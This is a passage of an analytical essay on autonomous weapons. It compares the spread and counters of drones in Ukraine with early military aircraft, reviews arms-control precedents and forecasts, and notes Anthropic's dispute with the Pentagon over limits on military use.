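On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in effect during the case.

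OpenAI, a rival company, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of the deadline. It said it also opposed the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it published ruled this out only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit would therefore weaken if the Pentagon loosened its directive.

Other suppliers' refusals have had limited effect. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after staff protests in 2018, and other companies continued the work. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in 2025. The Chinese drone maker DJI suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept reaching both armies through resellers. A refusal matters more when there are few other suppliers. Machine guidance, which runs on cheap computers and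 does not need a model like Claude, has many. Anthropic's limits would matter more for software that analyses intelligence or helps to plan attacks.

### How each side reads the record

Acting early against a new weapon seems to help only if the weapon later turns out to be of modest use. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons point to blinding lasers, where states acted before armies had a weapon they were unwilling to give up. They argue that governments should hurry while most autonomous weapons are still experimental. But the delegates of 1899 acted even earlier on aircraft, when they had little idea how useful aircraft would be in war. When that became clearer, the states most interested in aircraft stayed out.

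Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons see a closer match in the submarine. A rule that a person must approve every target requires a working link to that person, and armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts the link. The rule would take away the weapon's advantage when it matters most, as did the order that submarines surface and evacuate passengers before sinking a ship. This seems the strongest historical argument against a broad ban, at least while jamming remains common. It is weaker against a narrow ban, such as a treaty that forbids software to select people as targets, which could still allow a ship's automatic gun that fires at missiles.

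The difficulty of verification also supports the opponents' case. Inspectors could count missile launchers, but a drone that needs a person's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper on why rivals fail to cooperate, argues that every condition that helped nuclear, biological and chemical arms control is less favourable for AI. For example, civilian and military uses are hard to separate, entry is cheap, and no ready substitute exists. The paper cites the growth of drone use in Ukraine as confirmation, but no agreement limited those drones, so their spread is weak evidence of how well a ban would have held. Its argument also concerns AI development as a whole, whereas the laser protocol, if it worked, did so without restricting lasers in general.

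Supporters reply that a ban on use needs less inspection than a ban on possession. Investigators can look for evidence after an attack, as chemists did in Syria and as Ukrainian specialists did with the drone computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia. That takes weeks or months, and an army can deny the findings. The threat of retaliation is also weaker for autonomous weapons than it was for gas. Soldiers in Ukraine already face thousands of drones a day, so they might notice little difference if some of those drones began choosing their own targets.

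The treaty on anti-personnel mines has had mixed results. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped after 1997, even though the largest military powers never joined. But by early 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which borders all five and was never bound by the treaty.

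## Forecasts, and the argument from early aircraft to autonomous weapons

Supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons both rely on forecasts, because these weapons are still too rare for anyone to have watched them spread. People made similar forecasts about aircraft, and enough time has passed to check them.

### What people expected of aircraft

In 1911 Bertram Dickson, a former British artillery officer turned pilot, told a government committee that in a European war both sides would send up aeroplanes to gather information and would try to stop each other. He thought this would inevitably lead to armed aircraft fighting for supremacy of the air. He was right, and because he reasoned from what armies would want, he didn't need to know which gun would work. Major Siegert made a forecast about a particular device when he dismissed the synchronized gun, and his own side proved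 him wrong 18 months later.

Early forecasts of the damage aircraft would do were much worse than what happened in the First World War. In a 1908 novel, H. G. Wells imagined German airships wrecking New York and an air war that ended civilisation. German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the war.

The best-known forecast came from Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister who later held the office again. Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He calculated that defenders of one town had to watch sectors of ten to several hundred cubic miles, often full of cloud, and argued that no air force had enough fighters to find bombers in that much space. He concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He also doubted that any treaty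 against bombing would survive a war.

According to *It's that quote again* (2019), a post on the air power history blog Airminded, the government and the opposition both came to accept Baldwin's claim and disagreed only about what followed from it. Baldwin concluded that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour Party concluded that building them was futile.

An American magazine that reprinted the speech as *The Air Threat* comments that Baldwin was right in 1932, when no effective defence existed. His calculation failed because it assumed that fighters would always have to search for bombers by eye. In February 1935, a British experiment showed that a receiver could detect an aircraft by the radio waves it reflected. By 1940 radar stations were guiding fighter pilots to bombers, so the pilots no longer had to search for them.

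Most bombers got through in the Second World War, but losses added up over repeated raids. If defenders shoot down 5 per cent of the bombers on each raid, a crew has about a one-in-five chance of surviving 30 raids. British planners in 1937 expected a 60-day German attack to kill 600,000 people, but German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Baldwin was half right about treaties, since the rules against bombing towns collapsed but no European army dropped gas on a city.

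### The 2015 letter and other forecasts about machines

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (July 2015), from a group of AI researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter, which now has more than 34,000 signatures, compared autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov rifle, which is cheap, simple and found in almost every war.

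| What the signatories expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons feasible "within years, not decades" | Probably right: the first plausible reports of use date from 2024 to 2026 |
| Cheap, with no rare raw materials | Right about price, since a machine-guidance module can cost $300; less so about supply, which depends on Chinese parts |
| Mass production by all significant military powers | Not yet: the credible reports concern Russia and Ukraine, and the numbers seem small |
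| Sale on the black market to terrorists and warlords | No confirmed case |
| An arms race once any major power pushed ahead | Depends on whether the test is rapid improvement or a surge in budgets |

The signatories expressly left out remotely piloted drones, which have spread much as the signatories expected autonomous weapons to. This suggests that a low price alone may not be enough to spread autonomy, since a militia whose enemy can't jam its drones gains little from software that replaces the pilot.

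Whether a forecast looks right also depends on when someone checks it. In the early 2010s the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou wrote about a future of drone warfare. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) points out that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with its armoured columns, artillery barrages and trenches, at first looked nothing like his prediction. A reader who checked in 2022 would have called Chamayou wrong, but by 2025 both armies were mass-producing drones and had filled the front with them.

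In *Military Robots*, McCafferty (2016), then a US Army major, predicted that robots, including remotely piloted machines, would become "the fighting force of the future". McCafferty expected American reluctance to accept casualties to drive their adoption. Drones did become the main killing weapon in a large war within a decade, but in other armies and largely for other reasons, such as Ukraine's shortage of shells, aircraft and infantry.

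### The argument as a list of premises

*World War I was the crucible of air power* (2024), in the Australian think tank publication The Strategist, suggests that Ukraine could be to small drones what the First World War was to aircraft. In both wars, crews first corrected artillery fire, then attacked with improvised weapons, then looked for targets far behind the front, and eventually fought in the air. *The Five Epochs*, in the military history newsletter Tactical Notebook, makes the same comparison and adds that jamming then led to machine guidance and control by cable.

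Neither writer extends the comparison to weapons that choose their own targets. That extension needs five premises:

1. Observation from the air is valuable to an army.
2. Its value leads each side to attack the other's observers.
3. Each side soon copies the machines it captures.
4. Counters to each advantage arrive within months.
5. Autonomous weapons share the features that made these things true of aircraft.

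If all five are true, autonomous weapons should move from helping soldiers on the ground to fighting one another, and no side should keep a lead for long.

| Step | Aircraft | Months after August 1914 | Drones in Ukraine | Months after February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scouting and correction of artillery | August 1914 | 0 | February 2022 | 0 |
| One machine brings down another | 8 September 1914 (26 August in Russia's old calendar), by ramming | 1 | October 2022 | 8 |
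| Effective weapon for hunting observers | July 1915, synchronized gun | 11 | Summer 2024, interceptors directed by radar | About 29 |
| Specialised hunting units | August–September 1916, fighter squadrons | 24–25 | August 2024, Russia's Rubicon centre | 30 |
| Jamming of the control link | None, because the pilot was aboard | – | 2022–23 | About 10 |
| Machine probably chooses its own target | None | – | By July 2026 | 53 |

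The shared steps come in the same order, but an effective weapon against observers took two and a half times as long to appear with drones. One likely reason is that small drones are hard to find in the air without radar. In Ukraine, large-scale attacks on ground targets also came before large-scale fighting in the air, while armies in the First World War had fighters well before they had aircraft designed to attack trenches. The table leaves out many steps, and choosing only the ones that match makes any two histories look more alike than they were.

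### Whether armies will fight over observers again

The best-supported premise is that observation is valuable. In Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Greg Grant describe roughly 3,000 Ukrainian troops who fly observation drones round the clock along a 750-mile front, or about four people per mile. Brigade command posts show up to 60 of the video feeds at once, and a unit without drones overhead becomes very vulnerable.

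An autonomous attack drone may not provide reconnaissance. An observer in 1914 came back with his notes, and a piloted drone sends back its picture, but the V2U drones that Russia built without a modem could neither return nor transmit what they saw. Shooting one down prevents an attack but doesn't reduce what the enemy can see. The comparison with early aircraft fits autonomous drones better if they return or report what they saw.

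Autonomy could nevertheless make fights between machines more likely. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), by the defence analyst Stacie Pettyjohn, found that jamming was the most effective way to stop drones in Ukraine. Both armies also used tracking software to find and attack drone operators. Neither method would have worked against the aircraft of 1914, which carried their pilots, so armies had to shoot them down. An autonomous drone has no link to jam and no pilot to find while it is flying. Defenders can still shoot it, catch it in a net, deceive it, or attack the people who launch it and the factory that made it.

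### Whether wreckage still teaches the enemy

Armies still copy captured machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, went through the Pentagon's buying process in 18 months.

Software is harder to copy than an airframe. Engineers can examine the camera, computer and motors in wreckage, but the maker can encrypt the program that recognises targets. Ukrainian specialists could read the computer recovered in Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted. The maker can also change the software overnight, so a captured drone may soon differ from those still flying. A program that Russia trained to recognise Ukrainian vehicles would need retraining before Ukraine could use it.

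One reply is that the most useful thing to copy is often the idea. The Germans learned from Roland Garros's aircraft in 1915 that a fixed forward gun worked, and they supplied the mechanism themselves. Today much of the technology can be bought. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that simple components and open-source software have made precision widely available.

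How fast autonomy spreads may therefore depend on how much of it comes from civilian industry. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argued that military AI would spread quickly if it grew out of commercial products, but that if the important parts came from defence research, rivals would find them harder to imitate and the first users would keep a longer lead. CNAS's findings fit this argument. Russia quickly copied Ukraine's use of commercial and home-made drones, while Ukraine could not fully close Russia's lead in purpose-built military ones. Machine guidance so far resembles the commercial drones, but software that coordinates hundreds of aircraft under fire may be harder to copy.

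### The pace of a war and the pace of peace

Most estimates of how fast counters arrive in Ukraine fall within or below the two to ten months they took in the First World War. In a June 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, the filmmaker and writer Charles Ferguson put the useful life of a new drone at two to six months. Zagorodnyuk measures the cycle in months, weeks or sometimes days. The Kyiv Independent warns that a system that takes ten years to develop may be useless before it reaches the field. All three urge Western armies to move faster. Most of the quick changes are to radios and software, while cable guidance has resisted jamming for more than two years.

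The rapid development of 1915 took place in wartime, as did Ukraine's. European armies flew scouting aircraft for about five years before 1914 without fighting in the air, and inventors' designs for a synchronized gun went unused. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research centre, notes in *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* that both sides had years of experience with small military drones before the full-scale invasion, so the fast cycle after 2022 followed much slower work.

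The LUCAS drone shows how much slower a country at peace can be to respond to a new weapon. Russia was using Shaheds heavily in Ukraine by late 2022, and the United States first used LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed, in combat in early 2026, more than three years later. Germany, which was at war, had answered Garros's gun in less than three months.

Governments at peace can shorten the delay by learning from other countries' wars, as the Gulf states did when they asked for Ukrainian interceptors, though they mostly asked after the attacks began. The premise that counters arrive within months is therefore plausible for two industrial states at war but probably wrong for most other rivalries.

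### Whether autonomous weapons are a class at all

In adoption theory, a new weapon spreads when other armies can afford it and reorganise around it. That assumes there is a distinct weapon to adopt, but Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. Ifri, a French think tank, similarly found in 2026 that AI in the Ukraine war had served mainly as an enabler and had rarely made decisions independently.

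Horowitz and Kahn argue that even "drone" is too broad a category. They prefer to group drones by what they replace and how easily an army can afford to lose them. A large drone such as the Turkish TB2 replaces a surveillance aircraft or an attack helicopter, and a Shahed replaces a cruise missile. The uncrewed jets that fly beside fighters are too expensive to treat as disposable.

Different autonomous weapons mostly need different countermeasures, whereas weapons in the same class usually share them. A gun turret that stops an autonomous drone also stops a piloted drone of the same size, but does nothing against an autonomous submarine.

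The comparison with aircraft holds if it is made with one kind of autonomous weapon at a time. The combustion engine made aircraft, tanks and submarines possible, and each was copied and countered in its own way. The same may be true of autonomous attack drones, fighter jets and boats. The main exception could be deception, because a disguise that fools one weapon may fool several if they recognise targets with similar image software.

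Training data and factories are also unevenly distributed. In 2018 Horowitz thought that only real-world data could train most military algorithms well, which would favour armies with long combat experience. Simulation has since trained flying software better than he expected, as the AlphaDogfight program and the Delft racing drone show. It is less clear that simulation can teach software to recognise a camouflaged vehicle in fog.

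The gap in production is easier to measure. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) estimates that Ukraine made about four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025. By June 2026, the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through its Drone Dominance programme and received fewer than 3,000. At its 2025 rate, Ukraine would match the whole American order in about two days, although the types of system differ.

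Both armies in Ukraine also depend on Chinese parts. Ferguson puts Ukraine's reliance on them at perhaps 20 per cent, while Horowitz and colleagues say around 38 per cent of its drones relied on Chinese parts in 2025. The two figures probably measure different things.

The argument from aircraft can still hold when one side has less industrial capacity than the other. In 1914–18 the weaker alliance still copied and countered new aircraft, but both alliances could build aircraft in the thousands. If only one side can produce a weapon in quantity, the other may understand it perfectly and still be unable to counter it.

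### Whether drones have changed war or only added to it

Two well-known sceptical articles appeared before drones caused most of the losses in Ukraine. In 2022 Antonio Calcara and his co-authors described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding. They argued from the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh that drones remained vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces. In 2023 the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that losses in Ukraine were not unusual by the standards of the world wars, and that armies had again responded to new weapons by taking cover and spreading out.

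Pettyjohn took a middle position in 2024. She found that drones had transformed the battlefield, but that the change was evolutionary, because people still piloted them one at a time and each side quickly copied the other. Drones had made it harder to mass troops and achieve surprise, but attacks were still possible. Echoing Baldwin, she wrote that the drone "will not always get through", and that it didn't need to if armies could replace it cheaply.

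Some of that assessment is out of date. Pettyjohn wrote that artillery still dominated and that even large numbers of small drones could not match it. Zagorodnyuk reports that Ukraine's drone units now make up 20 per cent of its personnel and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties. Horowitz and colleagues attribute 75–85 per cent of casualties at the front to drones. Outsiders can't audit these wartime figures, but several sources agree that drones' share is now large. Pettyjohn's point about copying has held up better.

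More recently, she and Molly Campbell have argued that the United States lacks the defences, doctrine and urgency to counter drones, in an article summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America Isn't Ready for a Drone War* (2026). This is compatible with her 2024 view, because a weapon doesn't have to be revolutionary to endanger an army that has neglected it.

Zagorodnyuk thinks the changes do amount to a revolution in military affairs, which he defines as new technology leading to new ways of fighting and forcing lasting changes in how armies are organised. He argues that control of the air has split into layers, so an air force that controls the upper sky may not protect soldiers from drones at low altitude. He also argues that cheap precision weapons and constant observation let an enemy find and strike any large force that moves. He accepts that armies still need tanks and guns, but doesn't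 think this counts against a revolution, since earlier revolutions didn't abolish older weapons either.

David Deptula, a retired American general, has objected that Ukraine is a poor source of lessons because neither side has air superiority. The Strategist replies that fighter jets can't affordably intervene in the low, slow battle. The war with Iran offers some evidence on this question, because American aircraft had far more freedom there than either side's aircraft have in Ukraine. Horowitz and Kahn report that a drone attack still killed six American service members, and that the United Arab Emirates had counted 689 Iranian drones by 2 March. But most of Iran's drones were long-range weapons, not the small ones that kill soldiers at the front in Ukraine, so the two wars are not equivalent.

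Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "revolution". The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* counts a new capability as a revolution only if it gives one side a large advantage over its enemy. It cites the military analyst Amos Fox, who argues that drones can't take territory, hold it or seal a border. If both sides have similar drones, there can hardly be a revolution under this definition. Under Zagorodnyuk's definition, there can be one even if neither side gains an advantage, because the old methods stop working for both. The two definitions also conflict over early aircraft. By 1918 neither side had kept a lead in the air for long, but no army could have returned to fighting without air observation.

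*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, uses the Red Queen effect, biologists' name for an arms race that neither side wins, to explain how weapons can change quickly without moving the front. *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution* (Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth, 2026) distinguishes a revolution in military affairs from a broader military revolution, which allows for answers between yes and no.

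Some doubt that drones caused the stalemate. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, ask whether badly conducted attacks are to blame. The question is open because no well-trained NATO army has tried a large attack under such conditions. A Hoover Institution publication compares the drone with the machine gun, which also strengthened defence and made armies seek cover, and predicts that manpower and production will decide the war, as they did in 1918.

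Horowitz thinks the character of war has changed, because almost any country can now launch precise strikes in large numbers. In March 2026 he and Kahn predicted that weapons capable of such strikes would become a regular feature of war, like machine guns and tanks. Horowitz avoids the word "revolutionary", and said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War* that the American debate of the 1990s got lost in arguments over the term. He said it matters more to ask what is changing.

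Schmidt made the most sweeping claim, calling AI and drones in combat "the largest revolution in military affairs in history" in an interview for Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*. He has founded companies that develop drones for Ukraine, so he has a commercial interest in the claim.

In June 2026, Horowitz and colleagues argued that Ukraine was fielding new systems faster than Russia could develop counters, and that this had helped it retake 78 square miles in five days in February. But according to Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine also cut off Russian long-range drones from the Starlink satellite network that month. The gains may have come as much from the cutoff as from better drones.

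### What each side expects of autonomous weapons

Horowitz expects jamming to make more autonomy inevitable, since a weapon that depends on a communications link will often fail. He also thinks autocratic governments, which don't trust their own people, have a stronger incentive to remove people from decisions. Evidence from Ukraine on the second forecast is mixed. The best-documented drones without a link are Russian, but Ukraine is also testing software that selects targets, which suggests pressure at the front matters at least as much as the type of government.

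Ferguson made one of the few forecasts with a date. In June 2025 he wrote that within five years it would be terrifyingly easy to launch pre-emptive strikes on conventional targets. He expected cheap phone processors to put serious AI into every drone, and thought a meaningful treaty unlikely. He also wrote that the necessary computing power did not yet fit on a small drone. That was already out of date for simple target recognition, which the small computers on the V2Us that Ukraine recovered that summer could do. His later essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), describes the American military as increasingly crippled by its own obsolescence and treats Western dependence on China's drone industry as a danger.

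Zagorodnyuk writes of a revolution but is cautious about its timing. He calls fully autonomous weapons immature and says they often perform worse than people expect. He thinks autonomy will add to the changes that cheap, piloted drones have already made, and he repeats warnings that such weapons may reach criminals and repressive governments.

The sceptics mostly predict that defenders will find counters to drones. Fried doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant, because defences are improving quickly. The Hoover article gives a precedent from Pakistan, where American drone strikes killed many of their intended targets until the enemy learned how the drones worked and adapted. Pettyjohn thinks drones could still revolutionise war if they become more autonomous and better connected to other weapons.

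Both camps expect defence to require many tools. The Strategist cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute that calls for mobile radars, cameras, interceptors, missiles and guns whose shells burst near the target, with software to decide which drone to stop first. According to the article, an army that can't do this will either be destroyed or spend so much effort hiding that it can't fight. None of these tools needs the drone to have a radio link, so they should work against autonomous drones too.

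Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports a much bolder forecast from Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, who promised that by November Russia would complete a layered system able to counter drones across its entire territory. The difficulty is the one Baldwin described in 1932, that there are too few defenders for a very large volume of air. Radar solved much of this problem for high-flying bombers, but The Strategist notes that radars which filter out slow objects near the ground can also filter out slow, low drones.
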